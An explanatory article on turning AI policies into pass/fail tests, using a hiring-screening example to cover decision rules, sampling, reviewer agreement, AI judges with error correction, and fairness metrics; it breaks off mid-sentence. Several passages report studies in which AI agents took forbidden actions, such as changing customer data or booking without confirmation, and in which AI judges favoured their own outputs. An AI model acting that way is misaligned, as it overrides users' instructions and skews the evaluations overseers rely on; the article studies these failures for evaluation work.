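# Pass and fail criteria for policy compliance in AI systems: fairness thresholds, leakage probes and pre-registered criteria

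## What a pass or fail criterion consists of

A pass or fail criterion is a rule for deciding from measurements whether an AI system complies with a written policy. It consists of a metric (a quantity computed from the system's behaviour), a limit on that metric, and a rule for turning the measured result into a verdict. Organisations apply such criteria before they release a system, when they buy one, and when an auditor or regulator asks them to back up a claim. The policies cover matters such as discrimination, privacy and acceptable content. They are mostly in ordinary language, which testers cannot check directly against data.

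Long before AI, inspectors had to decide whether a grocery scale or a sample of waste water met a specification, using inexact instruments. *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide from the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), divides this work into three operations: measuring the property, comparing the result with the requirement, and deciding what to do next. AI testers do the same, but often without a usable requirement. OIML's waste water example has a limit of 10 nanograms of dissolved mercury per litre, whereas an AI policy may contain only the sentence "the system treats applicants fairly".

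### From a policy sentence to a test

Suppose an employer has adopted that sentence for a tool that decides which job applications advance to a recruiter. One reader takes "fairly" to mean that the tool advances the same share of every group. Another takes it to mean that equally qualified people have equal chances, and a third thinks of a right to appeal. Almost any test result fits one of these readings, so no result can show that the employer has broken the policy. A testable clause would require that the share of qualified applicants whom the tool wrongly rejects differ by at most 8 percentage points between Group A and Group B. Seven parts connect the vague sentence to a verdict.

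| Part | In the screening example |
|---|---|
| Clause | "The system treats applicants fairly" |
| Measurable claim | Qualified people in both groups have similar chances of advancing |
| Metric | False negative rate: the share of qualified people whom the tool wrongly rejects |
| Tolerance | A difference of at most 8 percentage points |
| Sample | 1,000 applicants from each group, one version of the tool |
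| Decision rule | How the measured difference and its uncertainty lead to a verdict |
| Consequence | After a fail, the employer holds the tool back until a retest |

The measurable claim settles most of the clause's meaning because it rules out the other readings. It also requires someone to establish who is qualified without relying on the tool's output. For example, recruiters could assess every application without seeing that output.

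A tolerance of zero would be useless here because two groups of a few hundred people hardly ever show identical rates, even when the tool's true rates for both are the same. How far above zero the tolerance should be depends on the harm an error would do. The College of Policing's *Validation and verification*, guidance for British police forces, advises them to weigh the consequences of each kind of error in the setting where they will use a tool. The tolerance should be very low if a missed case could leave someone at risk of death, but it can be higher if an error would only send anti-burglary leaflets to one postcode too many.

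The sample has to specify the version of the system as well as the people or inputs, because a verdict on one version does not cover a later one. *Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) describes an advisory chatbot whose operator rebuilt its document index every week. Over three rebuilds, the rate of fabricated answers on a fixed set of 500 questions rose from 3.2 to 7.1 percent, and nobody reassessed the system.

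OIML defines a decision rule as a documented rule for how to account for measurement uncertainty when accepting or rejecting an item. The simplest rule compares the measured value with the limit and ignores the uncertainty. That is not enough for systems whose output varies from run to run. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 26*, part of the Australian government's technical standard for AI, warns that a single run of a test case may not settle whether it has passed, and suggests repeated runs with thresholds.

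A criterion also includes the consequence of failing, which is easy to forget. *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (2026) describes software in which each control has a metric, a comparison operator, a threshold and one of three responses to a failure: log it, send a warning, or halt the release. The same failed test can therefore stop a deployment at one company and only be logged at another.

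Criteria in use often lack a part, most noticeably the limit. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), which classifies gaps in compliance with the European Union's AI Act, uses the term "threshold underspecification" for cases where developers measure a metric but define no absolute limit for acceptance. The term also covers a promise to be "better than baseline". When the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, audited providers of hiring tools, it found that one had never formally assessed accuracy and considered "at least better than random" good enough, according to Cloisters' *Nine takeaways for employment lawyers from the ICO's recent audit outcomes report*. That does set a minimum, but a tool could meet it while rejecting nearly half of the qualified applicants.

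### The screening tool and its data

The employer's full policy has three clauses.

- (a) The false negative rates of the two groups differ by at most 8 percentage points.
- (b) Fewer than 0.1 percent of probes, meaning test inputs designed to reveal training data, draw out personal data of past applicants.
- (c) At most 5 percent of the tool's written explanations break a content policy, and none does so severely.

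Clause (a) limits a difference between groups, and clause (b) limits the rate of an event that should hardly ever occur. Clause (c) combines an ordinary rate with an absolute ban, and people must judge the explanations before anything can be counted.

The data for clause (a) come from 2,000 applicants.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qualified | 400 | 400 |
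| Qualified who advance | 340 | 320 |
| Unqualified who advance | 160 | 70 |
| Selection rate | 500/1,000 = 50% | 390/1,000 = 39% |
| False negative rate | 60/400 = 15% | 80/400 = 20% |
| False positive rate | 160/600 = 26.7% | 70/600 = 11.7% |

The selection rate is the share of all people in a group whom the tool advances, qualified or not. The false negative rate is the share of qualified people whom the tool rejects. The tool rejects 60 qualified people in Group A and 80 in Group B. The false positive rate is the share of the 600 unqualified people in each group whom the tool advances.

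The measured difference in false negative rates is 5 points, within the tolerance of 8. Selection rates differ by 11 points and false positive rates by 15, but clause (a) puts no limit on either. Most of the gap in selection rates arises because the tool lets through more than twice as many unqualified applicants in Group A. An employer that used selection rates as its metric, as the American four-fifths rule does, would get a different result from the same 2,000 people.

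### From the sample to the true rate

Testers measured those 5 points among the 800 qualified people in the test. The policy applies to everyone the tool will screen, and testers can only estimate the rate among all of them, called the true rate. Another 2,000 applicants drawn from the same population would give somewhat different figures.

A confidence interval puts a range around the estimate. Testers calculate a 95 percent interval by a method that, over many repeated samples, would capture the true value about 95 times in 100. For the difference between the two false negative rates the usual approximation is

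0.05 ± 1.96 × √(0.15 × 0.85/400 + 0.20 × 0.80/400) = 0.05 ± 0.053,

or from about −0.3 to 10.3 percentage points. The range includes zero, so the groups may not differ at all. It also includes 10, which would be a clear breach of clause (a).

A significance test calculates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the measured one if there were no true difference. Here that probability is about 6 percent, just above the conventional 5 percent cutoff, so the gap is not statistically significant. That result does not amount to a pass, because the test compared the data with a difference of zero, while the policy's limit is 8 points. An equivalence test uses the policy's limit and gives a pass only if the data show that the difference is within it.

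Power is the probability that a test detects a real difference of a given size. If the true rates were 15 and 23 percent, a gap of 8 points, a significance test with 400 qualified people in each group would detect a difference in about 82 percent of samples. With 100 in each group, it would do so in only about 30 percent. An employer could therefore improve its chances of passing under a rule of "pass unless the difference is significant" by testing fewer people, which is reason enough to reject the rule.

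One remedy is a third verdict, "insufficient information", for when there are too few data to support a pass or a fail. If the decision rule requires the whole interval to lie on one side of 8 points, the screening tool gets this verdict on clause (a), despite its measured 5 points. In industrial testing, the international standard ISO 10576 similarly allows a second stage of testing to reduce the risk of a wrong decision, according to the summary in iTeh Standards' *Statistical methods*.

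### False passes and false fails

A false pass occurs when a system that breaks the policy passes, and a false fail occurs when a system that meets the policy fails. Both are errors about the tool, whereas false negatives and false positives in the hiring example are errors about applicants. The terms overlap in older literature, where inspectors also call a false pass a "false positive".

Suppose the employer uses the simplest decision rule, passing the tool whenever the measured difference is 8 points or less. If the true rates are 15 and 25 percent, the tool breaks clause (a), but about a quarter of samples of this size would show 8 points or less and give a false pass. If the true rates are 15 and 21 percent, the tool complies, but a little over a fifth of samples would show more than 8 points and give a false fail. Four times as many applicants would reduce both risks to 7 or 8 percent.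 Even good measurements do not help much close to the limit. OIML calculates that, under this simple rule, a measured value almost on the limit can carry a 50 percent chance of a wrong decision.

The two errors harm different people. OIML calls the probability of false acceptance the consumer's risk, because the user of a faulty item often bears the consequences, and the probability of false rejection the producer's risk, because the producer cannot sell an item that failed. For the screening tool, a false pass first harms qualified people in Group B who lose a chance at a job and will probably never learn why. The employer also loses good candidates and may later face a legal claim. After a false fail, the provider loses a sale or has to redesign the tool, and the employer loses time. A false fail can also hurt applicants if the recruiters who screen them in the meantime are less even-handed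 than the tool.

With the data fixed, reducing the risk of a false pass increases the risk of a false fail, and vice versa. Setting the limit for the measured value inside the tolerance makes false passes rarer, while setting it outside makes false fails rarer. OIML illustrates a limit outside the tolerance with speeding tickets. Police who want to be 99.9 percent sure that a driver exceeded 100 km/h, using a radar with an uncertainty of 2 percent, should issue a ticket only for readings of about 107 km/h or more. This suits an authority that must prove a violation before it punishes someone. An employer that wants to assure applicants that its tool is safe to use must instead show compliance, so its measured difference should be well below 8.

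### Who sets the numbers

Legislators tend to set a goal and leave others to choose the number. The European Commission's *Article 9* page gives the current text of the AI Act's risk management provision, which requires providers of high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, to test them against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" appropriate to their purpose. The remaining risk must also be "judged to be acceptable". The article gives no figure for the thresholds or the acceptable risk. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027, so providers have about a year to set their own figures.

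Standards bodies have so far mainly supplied procedures. In its outline for a standard on AI testing, the American standards institute NIST expected to avoid detailed prescriptions because methods are changing so quickly. Regulators and auditors set some specific criteria case by case. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam and Davidovic, 2024), for example, derives criteria for the bias audits of hiring algorithms that New York City requires. Much of the work is still left to companies. *Executable Governance for AI* (2025) notes that their experts spend hours turning broad guidance into checks that a particular system can pass or fail.

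Researchers disagree about whether companies should choose the limits. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, argue that a public authority should set the acceptable probability of failure and that engineers should only test against it. They model this on aviation, where a safety-critical function such as flight control may fail with a probability of no more than one in a billion per hour. Paul and Nandy let the organisation that deploys the system set its own limit, provided that it records its reasons. For robustness against hostile inputs, they require a pass rate that is the higher of two values. One is a minimum taken from the state of the art, and the other is the level the provider claimed in its documentation, less a declared allowance. With a minimum of 90 percent, a claim of 95 percent and an allowance of 3 percentage points, the system would need a pass rate of 92 percent.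 An assessor can follow and dispute every step of this calculation. But a provider can lower the required rate, down to the minimum, by claiming less, and it has a reason to do so because a false fail harms the provider, while most of the harm from false passes falls on other people. The scheme is therefore only as strict as the minimum, which someone outside the company has to set.

*Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* (Boban, 2025) is a testing framework from a network of British government testers. It calls for teams to write down target values at the planning stage and to finish testing with a recommendation to proceed, proceed with conditions, or rework the system. An example line for a test report gives false negative rates of 5 percent for one group and 9 percent for another, a disparity of 4 points. An example scorecard passes a system for fairness because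 it shows no significant disparity above 3 percent. The framework leaves each department to decide which figure suits its own service, and the examples give no sample sizes. With 100 qualified people in each group, the 95 percent interval around the 4-point disparity would run from about −3 to 11 points.

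## How human reviewers judge compliance with a written policy

Clause (c) of the employer's policy limits content violations to 5 percent of the tool's written explanations and bans severe violations outright. Reviewers test compliance by labeling the explanations, and some of their labels are wrong. A fixed procedure reduces these errors, and having two people label the same explanations gives an idea of how many remain.

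### The rubric

A rubric turns a policy into questions with a fixed set of answers. Suppose the content policy forbids explanations that misstate the application or cite a protected characteristic, such as health or ethnic origin. Its rubric could define four levels.

| Level | Definition | Example | Effect under clause (c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant | Accurate and related to the job | "The post requires a forklift licence and the application lists none" | None |
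| Minor violation | An error that plays no part in the decision | Gives six years of experience as five | Counts towards the 5 percent |
| Serious violation | An error offered as a reason for the decision | Denies a licence that the application lists | Counts towards the 5 percent |
| Severe violation | A protected characteristic offered as a reason | "Her recent illness makes regular attendance unlikely" | A single case breaks the clause |

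*PROBE* (Mishra, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives each of the 20 policies of a simulated flight-booking assistant a severity weight between 0.5 and 4. In a simple weighted total, eight failures to mention an upgrade would count as much as one booking that the customer never confirmed. An employer with an absolute ban should therefore count severe violations separately.

The most useful examples in a rubric are borderline cases, since reviewers would get the obvious ones right without help. For example, "The applicant has not worked in accounting since 2021" may be a plain remark about experience, or it may penalise someone for parental leave or illness. The rubric should include a case like this, with its label and the reason for that label.

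Few authors foresee these cases, so they test the rubric first. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) used about 50 pilot items to find missing rules, and revised its guidelines before formal labelling began. Revision can greatly improve agreement. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) reports that agreement among three annotators looking for arguments with unstated premises rose from 0.018 in the first training set to 0.454 in the third, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The first improvement came when annotators had to write out the premises and conclusion they had reconstructed. A similar rule for the screening tool would require reviewers to quote the offending words and name the rule those words break.

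### Random and targeted samples

Suppose a trial run on past applications produces 10,000 explanations, too many to read, so reviewers check a random sample of 300. If they find 12 violations, the estimated violation rate is 4 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 2.3 to 6.9 percent.

A targeted sample consists of cases where someone expects trouble, such as rejections of people with career breaks or texts containing the word "health". If reviewers find 50 violations in 200 of these, the 25 percent rate mostly reflects how well the testers searched. Only the random sample estimates the rate that clause (c) limits. Pooling the two samples would give 62 violations in 500, or 12.4 percent, and a tool with a true rate of 4 percent would fail.

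Targeted cases matter when reviewers check the ban on severe violations, because a random sample of 300 explanations will probably miss a violation that happens once in 5,000. One severe violation in either sample breaks the ban. Finding none is only partial evidence of compliance, and its strength depends on how many random cases the reviewers have read.

Testers can combine the two aims if they know each case's chance of selection. For example, they might read 100 of the 500 explanations that mention a career break and 100 of the other 9,500, choosing at random within each group. Each label then stands for 5 explanations in the first group and 95 in the second. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) used such weights to let 120 labelled conversations represent 2,160 between AI agents and simulated customers. The agents had attempted each task 24 times, so Im treated tasks, rather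 than conversations, as the independent units. Explanations for the same vacancy may likewise share wording and faults, and 300 explanations from 10 vacancies contain less information than 300 from 300 different vacancies.

### Blind labelling and adjudication

At least two reviewers label each sampled explanation without seeing each other's answers. *Guidelines for the Annotation and Visualization of Legal Argumentation Structures* (2026), a manual for work on Chinese court decisions, also forbids annotators from adding personal rules as they work. Im's two reviewers saw the policy, the conversation and the agent's actions, but not which model was used, whether its safeguards were on, or what any automatic evaluator had decided.

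In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) asked 410 annotators to assign themes to quotes from community conversations. Some worked alone, while others saw labels suggested by an AI model. The suggestions did not make annotators faster, but they felt more confident and adopted the suggestions so often that the distribution of labels changed. When the researchers scored AI models against these labels, the models' measured performance rose significantly. An employer that lets reviewers see an AI judge's verdict first will therefore overestimate how good the judge is.

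A third person, or the two reviewers together, then settles the disputes. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), a senior haematologist did this for questions about patient records. The haematologist also classified each disagreement as one that could change a clinical decision, one that could not, or one where the question or the evidence was ambiguous. In a policy test, the rubric's writers can use a log like this to see what to repair.

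The original labels should be kept, because agreement measured after reviewers discuss a case will look perfect. Disputed cases should also stay in the sample. The myeloma study excluded cases in which the adjudicator also abstained, which is reasonable when a record contains no answer. In a compliance test, the same rule could remove the hardest explanations and make the tool look better than it is.

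### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose the two reviewers have labelled a pilot set of 200 explanations. The set mixes random and targeted cases, so its violation rate is irrelevant to clause (c).

| | Reviewer 2: complies | Reviewer 2: violates |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1: complies | 170 | 10 |
| Reviewer 1: violates | 10 | 10 |

They agree on 180 of 200, or 90 percent. Much of that could be luck. Each reviewer calls 90 percent of the explanations compliant, and two people who handed out labels at random in those proportions would agree in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 percent of cases. Cohen's kappa measures how far the observed agreement (p_o) exceeds this chance agreement (p_e), as a share of the largest possible excess:

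κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. A common convention calls values from 0.41 to 0.60 moderate and those from 0.61 to 0.80 substantial. The value of 0.44 here is moderate, but it still reflects a weakness, because each reviewer flagged 20 explanations as violations and only 10 of them were the same.

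Kappa also depends on how common violations are. In each of the following sets, the reviewers agree on 180 of 200 explanations and split evenly on the other 20.

| Both say "complies" | Both say "violates" | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 90 | 90% | 0.80 |
| 170 | 10 | 90% | 0.44 |
| 178 | 2 | 90% | 0.11 |

When almost everything complies, chance agreement is close to 90 percent, and a few disputes remove most of the agreement beyond chance. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) reports that a committee of three AI models agreed with a human baseline on 24 of 30 agent runs, yet kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.14. The human reviewers had found five violations, and the committee found only one of them. A committee that passed every run without reading it would have agreed with the human reviewers on 25 of 30.

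A policy that requires "kappa of at least 0.6" is therefore incomplete unless it also specifies the mix of cases. The choice of statistic also matters. Gwet's AC1, which reacts less to rare categories, is 0.88 for the same 200 labels that give a kappa of 0.44. Reporting the full table of four counts lets readers calculate whichever statistic they prefer and see how often the reviewers agreed on violations.

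### When the policy is the problem

In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) distinguish three causes of disagreement among annotators: mistakes in carrying out the task, ambiguous wording in the policy, and differences in values. They trained simple, readable models to imitate individual annotators and compared the rules the models had learned. The data included 350 chatbot conversations, each rated for safety by 123 people.

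Some annotators called a conversation unsafe because the user wrote something harmful, although the task was to judge the chatbot's reply. Better instructions and quality control can address this mistake. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, or when it asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The policy did not clearly cover either case, so the policy writers had to decide. Differences in values are harder to settle. In one conversation, the chatbot suggested tea for a cough, which could be read as medical advice. College-educated annotators as a group labelled it unsafe, while those with at most a high school education labelled it safe. A majority vote would produce a label in all of these situations without recording why the annotators disagreed.

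The pattern of disputes helps to show whether the reviewers were careless or the policy was unclear. Suppose Reviewer 1 alone flagged 10 explanations, 9 of which mention a career break, and Reviewer 2 alone flagged another 10, 8 of which predict that the applicant "would not fit in with the team". Each reviewer is consistent and has filled a different gap in the policy, whereas careless reviewers would have disagreed about all kinds of explanations. The policy writers should decide whether each kind of statement is a violation, add the cases to the rubric, and have the reviewers label a fresh set. An employer might well want a lawyer's view on the career breaks first.

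Clarifying the criteria sometimes improves agreement only modestly. Im's reviewers at first agreed on policy compliance in 65 percent of conversations. They then met and decided that an agent complies if the final outcome does, even if it made and corrected a mistake along the way. When they judged the same conversations again, agreement rose to 74 percent, but kappa was still low at 0.31 because both reviewers now called more conversations compliant, which raised the agreement expected by chance. If two careful reviewers still disagree on about a quarter of the cases, a measured violation rate of 4 percent is weak evidence that the true rate is below 5 percent. The employer would do better to split the policy into narrower questions before collecting more labels.

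### AI models as judges

An AI judge is a language model that reads an output, usually together with the policy or rubric, and returns a verdict. Having it read all 10,000 explanations costs less than paying people to read a few hundred. How far its verdicts can be trusted depends on how closely they match human labels, and measurements of this match from 2026 vary greatly.

*EUDAIMONIA* (2026) reports one of the better results, for chatbot responses that six annotators checked against a rubric of violations. Mishra and colleagues got one of the worst when they compared a judge with two human annotators on four of their flight-booking policies, including the rule that the assistant must get explicit confirmation before booking.

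| Study | Agreement between people | Agreement between judge and people |
|---|---|---|
| *EUDAIMONIA* | 88.9%, kappa 0.76 | 86.7%, kappa 0.71 |
| *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* | 90%, kappa 0.52 | 80%, kappa 0.14 |
| Mishra and colleagues | 99.5%, kappa 0.99 | 39.6%, kappa 0.08 |

In the last row, the judge flagged 77 percent of the 208 cases as violations, while the two people flagged 20 percent. All of the judge's flags on the confirmation rule were wrong. This failure was not due to a vague policy, because the two people, both members of the research team, disagreed on only 1 case.

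Im's judges mostly erred in the other direction. In 11 of the labelled conversations, the agent had changed a customer's data against the policy, for instance by cancelling a booking it should have left alone. A judge built on a small model passed all 11, with or without the policy text. A much stronger model passed 6 of them without the policy. With the policy, it caught all 11 but also failed 40 of the 55 conversations in which the agent had done everything right. None of the four automatic evaluators that Im ran on the whole collection judged policy compliance better than a rule that marks every conversation compliant.

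Running the same judge again does not expose such errors. Im's small judge gave the same answer twice in 98 percent of conversations, and repeated calls to Mishra and colleagues' judge agreed on more than 90 percent of labels. Using several different judges is more informative. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) used three AI models to judge 5,000 responses against OpenAI's written rules for its models. One flagged 48.1 percent of the responses and the other two flagged 35.5 and 36.5 percent, mostly because they interpreted the rules differently. With gaps that large, an employer could choose the judge that gives the verdict it wants. A judge may also favour models related to it. *SpecEval* (2025) found that two of the models it tested gave slightly higher scores to their own outputs.

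Human reviewers make mistakes too. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) reports a second look by its author at twelve disagreements with an AI judge. Five were the author's errors, three were the judge's, and four were borderline.

### Correcting the judge's count

A judge that makes errors can still give a usable count of violations if its sensitivity and specificity are known. Sensitivity is the share of true violations that it flags, and specificity is the share of compliant explanations that it leaves unflagged. Testers estimate both on a calibration set that people and the judge have labelled independently.

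If the true violation rate is θ, the judge's flags come from two places: violations that it catches and compliant explanations that it flags by mistake. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) writes the share of flagged outputs, p, as

p = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

and solves for θ. The result is the Rogan–Gladen formula, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

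θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the judge flags 8 percent of the 10,000 explanations, with a sensitivity of 80 percent and a specificity of 95 percent. Then

θ = (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.75 = 0.04

The tool would have failed at the uncorrected rate of 8 percent, but the corrected estimate of 4 percent is within the limit. More than half of the 800 flags are probably mistakes, since wrongly flagging 5 percent of the 9,600 compliant explanations would produce 480 flags.

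The estimate inherits the uncertainty of the calibration set. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give its variance as

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/m₀ + θ² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/m₁] / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)²

where n is the number of explanations judged, m₀ the number of compliant cases in the calibration set and m₁ the number of violations. With n = 10,000, m₀ = 400 and m₁ = 100, the standard error (the square root of the variance) is about 1.5 percentage points. The one-sided 95 percent upper bound is 4 + 1.645 × 1.46, or about 6.4 percent. That is above the limit of 5, so the tool does not pass. The corresponding lower bound is 1.6 percent, so it does not fail either, and the verdict on the 5 percent limit is "insufficient information".

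More than 90 percent of the variance in the estimate comes from the specificity, which the testers measured on only 400 compliant cases. If the specificity were 96 percent instead of 95, the estimate would be 5.3 percent. Having the judge read another 100,000 explanations would hardly reduce the variance.

Lee and colleagues also ask whether people should label a random sample instead of relying on a judge. On Chatbot Arena, a collection of human preferences between chatbot answers, none of the seven judges they tested would have beaten human labelling on the same budget. On an easier benchmark, one judge did. Human labelling is better for the screening tool. If people labelled 500 randomly chosen explanations and the estimate was 4 percent, the upper bound would be about 5.4 percent, one percentage point lower than the corrected judge achieves with 500 calibration cases.

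The formula also assumes that the judge's error rates are the same in the calibration set and in the explanations under test. This assumption can easily fail. At a true rate of 4 percent, reviewers would have to read about 2,500 random explanations to find 100 violations, so testers will look for them in targeted samples, where violations may be more blatant. If the judge catches 80 percent of the blatant ones but only 60 percent of ordinary ones, the same 8 percent flag rate implies a true rate of about 5.5 percent, which breaks the policy. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which compared comments from scientific peer reviews, relied on the same assumption. It measured a model's error rates on 164 pairs of comments and used them to correct the model's counts over 65,704 pairs, and it lists the assumption of constant error rates as a limitation.

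*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports that using one calibration set for two different systems can rank the worse system above the better one, with a confidence interval that looks convincing. This risk grows as the denominator of the formula, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, approaches zero. On biology questions, one judge's value for this denominator was 0.09 when it graded one model's answers and 0.38 when it graded another's. An employer that replaces its tool with a new version therefore needs new calibration labels. It also needs separate labels for each group of applicants if it wants to compare violation rates between groups.

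Prediction-powered inference is a more general method that works for averages and other quantities as well as for yes-or-no rates. People label a random sample of the outputs, the judge labels everything, and testers correct the judge's overall result by the average difference between human and judge in the sample. A refined version, PPI++, adds a weight λ:

estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate overall − judge's rate in the sample)

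Setting λ = 1 gives the original method, and setting λ = 0 leaves the judge out. Testers choose the λ that gives the smallest variance, so a poor judge has little influence. The sample has to represent the outputs under test, whereas the Rogan–Gladen formula can be used with a calibration set that has a different share of violations. If all the methods below give an estimate of 4 percent, their upper bounds for the screening tool are approximately as follows.

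| Method | Human labels | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | 400 compliant cases, 100 violations | 6.4% |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 1 | 500 random cases | 5.8% |
| Human labels alone | 500 random cases | 5.4% |
| PPI++, best λ (about 0.37) | 500 random cases | 5.2% |

None of them supports a pass. Bringing the bound below 5 percent would take about 760 random human labels with PPI++ and about 1,040 without the judge, so the judge reduces the employer's reading by roughly a quarter. All of these methods treat the human labels as correct, so none can remove an error that the reviewers share.

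### Which cases reach a person

An organisation can let the AI system settle the clear cases and send the uncertain ones to people, instead of correcting a total. British government guidance describes this approach. In *Beyond accuracy*, a study of AI assurance in public services, Yorke (2026) tested how much this approach depends on technical details.

Yorke had GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions to the British Prime Minister into 21 policy topics and compared the results with labels from human coders. Yorke tested eight configurations that a public body might plausibly choose. Some prompts, for instance, included worked examples, and some asked the model to reason before it answered. Yorke also examined 37 British and European policy documents, which call for testing and human oversight but leave organisations to choose many of the measures and thresholds.

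Each of the eight configurations matched the human labels between 68.2 and 70.3 percent of the time, but 24.3 percent of the questions received different labels from different configurations. On 191 questions, all eight gave the same label and the human coders had chosen another. The coders were not necessarily right. For example, one MP asked about a refuge for women facing violence, which was running out of money. The coders and five configurations filed the question under law and crime, while the other three configurations chose social welfare. Keeping only the questions on which all eight configurations agreed raises the standard configuration's accuracy from 69.6 to 79.0 percent, even though the labels stay the same.

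Yorke scored each answer using the probabilities that the model assigned to the topic codes, and flagged every answer scoring below 0.99 for human review. This rule flagged 41.0 percent of the answers in one configuration, but only 0.9 percent, the lowest share, in the configuration that reasoned step by step. Accuracy among the unflagged answers in that configuration was 68.7 percent, barely above the 68.5 percent for all its answers. In the standard configuration, the rule flagged 36.0 percent of the answers, and accuracy among the rest was 83.6 percent.

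The size of this range needs a caveat, because the procedure took the score from the probability at one selected position in the model's output. When reasoning came first, that position could precede the final answer, so the score may not have measured confidence in the answer. The result shows that "a person reviews all uncertain cases" is not yet a testable rule, but it does not show that reasoning makes models overconfident. Yorke also did not test what reviewers would have done with the flagged cases. An employer that adopts such a rule should specify how it computes the score and check a random sample of the cases that the rule leaves unflagged.

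### Reading beyond the rubric

A rubric covers only the problems its writers anticipated. Reviewers should therefore be able to describe a problem that fits no category, and someone should read those notes before the next revision. Some harms become visible only across many cases. For example, each explanation might comply on its own, but a reviewer who reads fifty in a row might notice that the tool suggests "a more junior role" almost exclusively to women.

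Reading conversations can also reveal faults that failure rates alone cannot locate. Im tested safeguards that checked an agent's actions before they took effect, and found no significant reduction in forbidden changes. In retail tasks, the safeguards seemed to make results worse. Im followed individual conversations step by step and found a reason. The checking model received only the first 800 characters of each message. In one case, the order status it needed began at character 950, so it rejected a legitimate request five times for lack of evidence.

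Human reviewers get tired after several hundred explanations and may start to skim. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) describes task quotas and regular breaks for its annotators. Testers can also mix in a few explanations that the reviewer has already labelled, to check whether the labels change.

Deference to AI recommendations is better documented, including in hiring. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people chose among equally qualified job candidates with recommendations from a simulated AI system. According to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, participants chose white and non-white candidates equally often when they had no recommendations or neutral ones. When the recommendations were severely biased, participants followed them about 90 percent of the time. Human review can also reduce bias. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), recruiters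 who reviewed AI recommendations raised a gender-fairness score from at most 0.699 to 0.791, although some bias remained.

Blind labelling protects against deference, but it doesn't correct a bias that reviewers share. If both of the employer's reviewers consider remarks about "team fit" harmless, they will pass every such explanation and their kappa will be high. An AI judge calibrated on their labels will look accurate when it passes them too. Reviewers from different backgrounds, including some from outside the company, make a shared bias less likely. The employer also has to decide in advance how much weight to give one reviewer's well-founded objection, including whether it can block a pass.

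## Fairness metrics and the limits set on them

Clause (a) of the employer's policy limits the difference in false negative rates, but other group fairness metrics can be calculated from the same 2,000 applications. These metrics all compare a system's decisions between groups of people, and a tool can be fair by one metric and unfair by another. Sometimes no tool could satisfy all of them. Lawmakers and standards bodies have made different choices about which metric to use and who sets its limit.

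### Four metrics on the same applicants

Demographic parity means equal selection rates across groups. Fairness can also mean equal opportunity (equal false negative rates among the qualified), predictive equality (equal false positive rates among the unqualified) or predictive parity (equal precision). Precision is the share of advanced applicants who are qualified, so equal precision makes a recommendation equally reliable for every group. Computer scientists often use these last three names, and Napolitano (2026) uses them in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means*.

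| Metric | Group A | Group B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 500/1,000 = 50% | 390/1,000 = 39% | 11 points |
| False negative rate | 60/400 = 15% | 80/400 = 20% | 5 points |
| False positive rate | 160/600 = 26.7% | 70/600 = 11.7% | 15 points |
| Precision | 340/500 = 68% | 320/390 = 82% | 14 points |

If the employer applied its tolerance of 8 points to each measured difference, the tool would stay within the limit on false negative rates and exceed it on the other three measures. Group B's higher precision reflects stricter treatment rather than an advantage. Applicants in Group B must meet a higher standard to advance, so those who advance are more often qualified, but the tool also does not advance more of the group's qualified applicants.

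The right metric for a policy depends on whom the errors hurt. The employer chose to measure false negatives because they deny qualified people a chance at a job. In fraud detection, the system selects people for investigation, so the false positive rate matters more because innocent people are most at risk. Precision matters to the recruiters, who would find that nearly a third of the people advanced from Group A were unqualified.

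Demographic parity is the only one of the four metrics that does not depend on anyone's judgement of who is qualified. Suppose the recruiters who supplied the labels had underrated Group B and marked 100 qualified people as unqualified, and the tool had rejected all 100. The true false negative rate for Group B would be 180 out of 500, or 36 percent, but the measured rate would still be 20 percent. The selection rate of 39 percent would be correct either way. However, an employer can reach demographic parity by advancing unqualified people from one group, or by choosing at random.

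### Why the metrics can conflict

In the running example, the base rate, which is the share of people who are qualified, is 40 percent in each group. Because the base rates are equal, the tool could equalise all four metrics at once by treating Group A as it now treats Group B. When base rates differ, equality on some metrics rules out equality on others.

Alexandra Chouldechova published the identity behind this conflict in 2017. With p for the base rate, it reads

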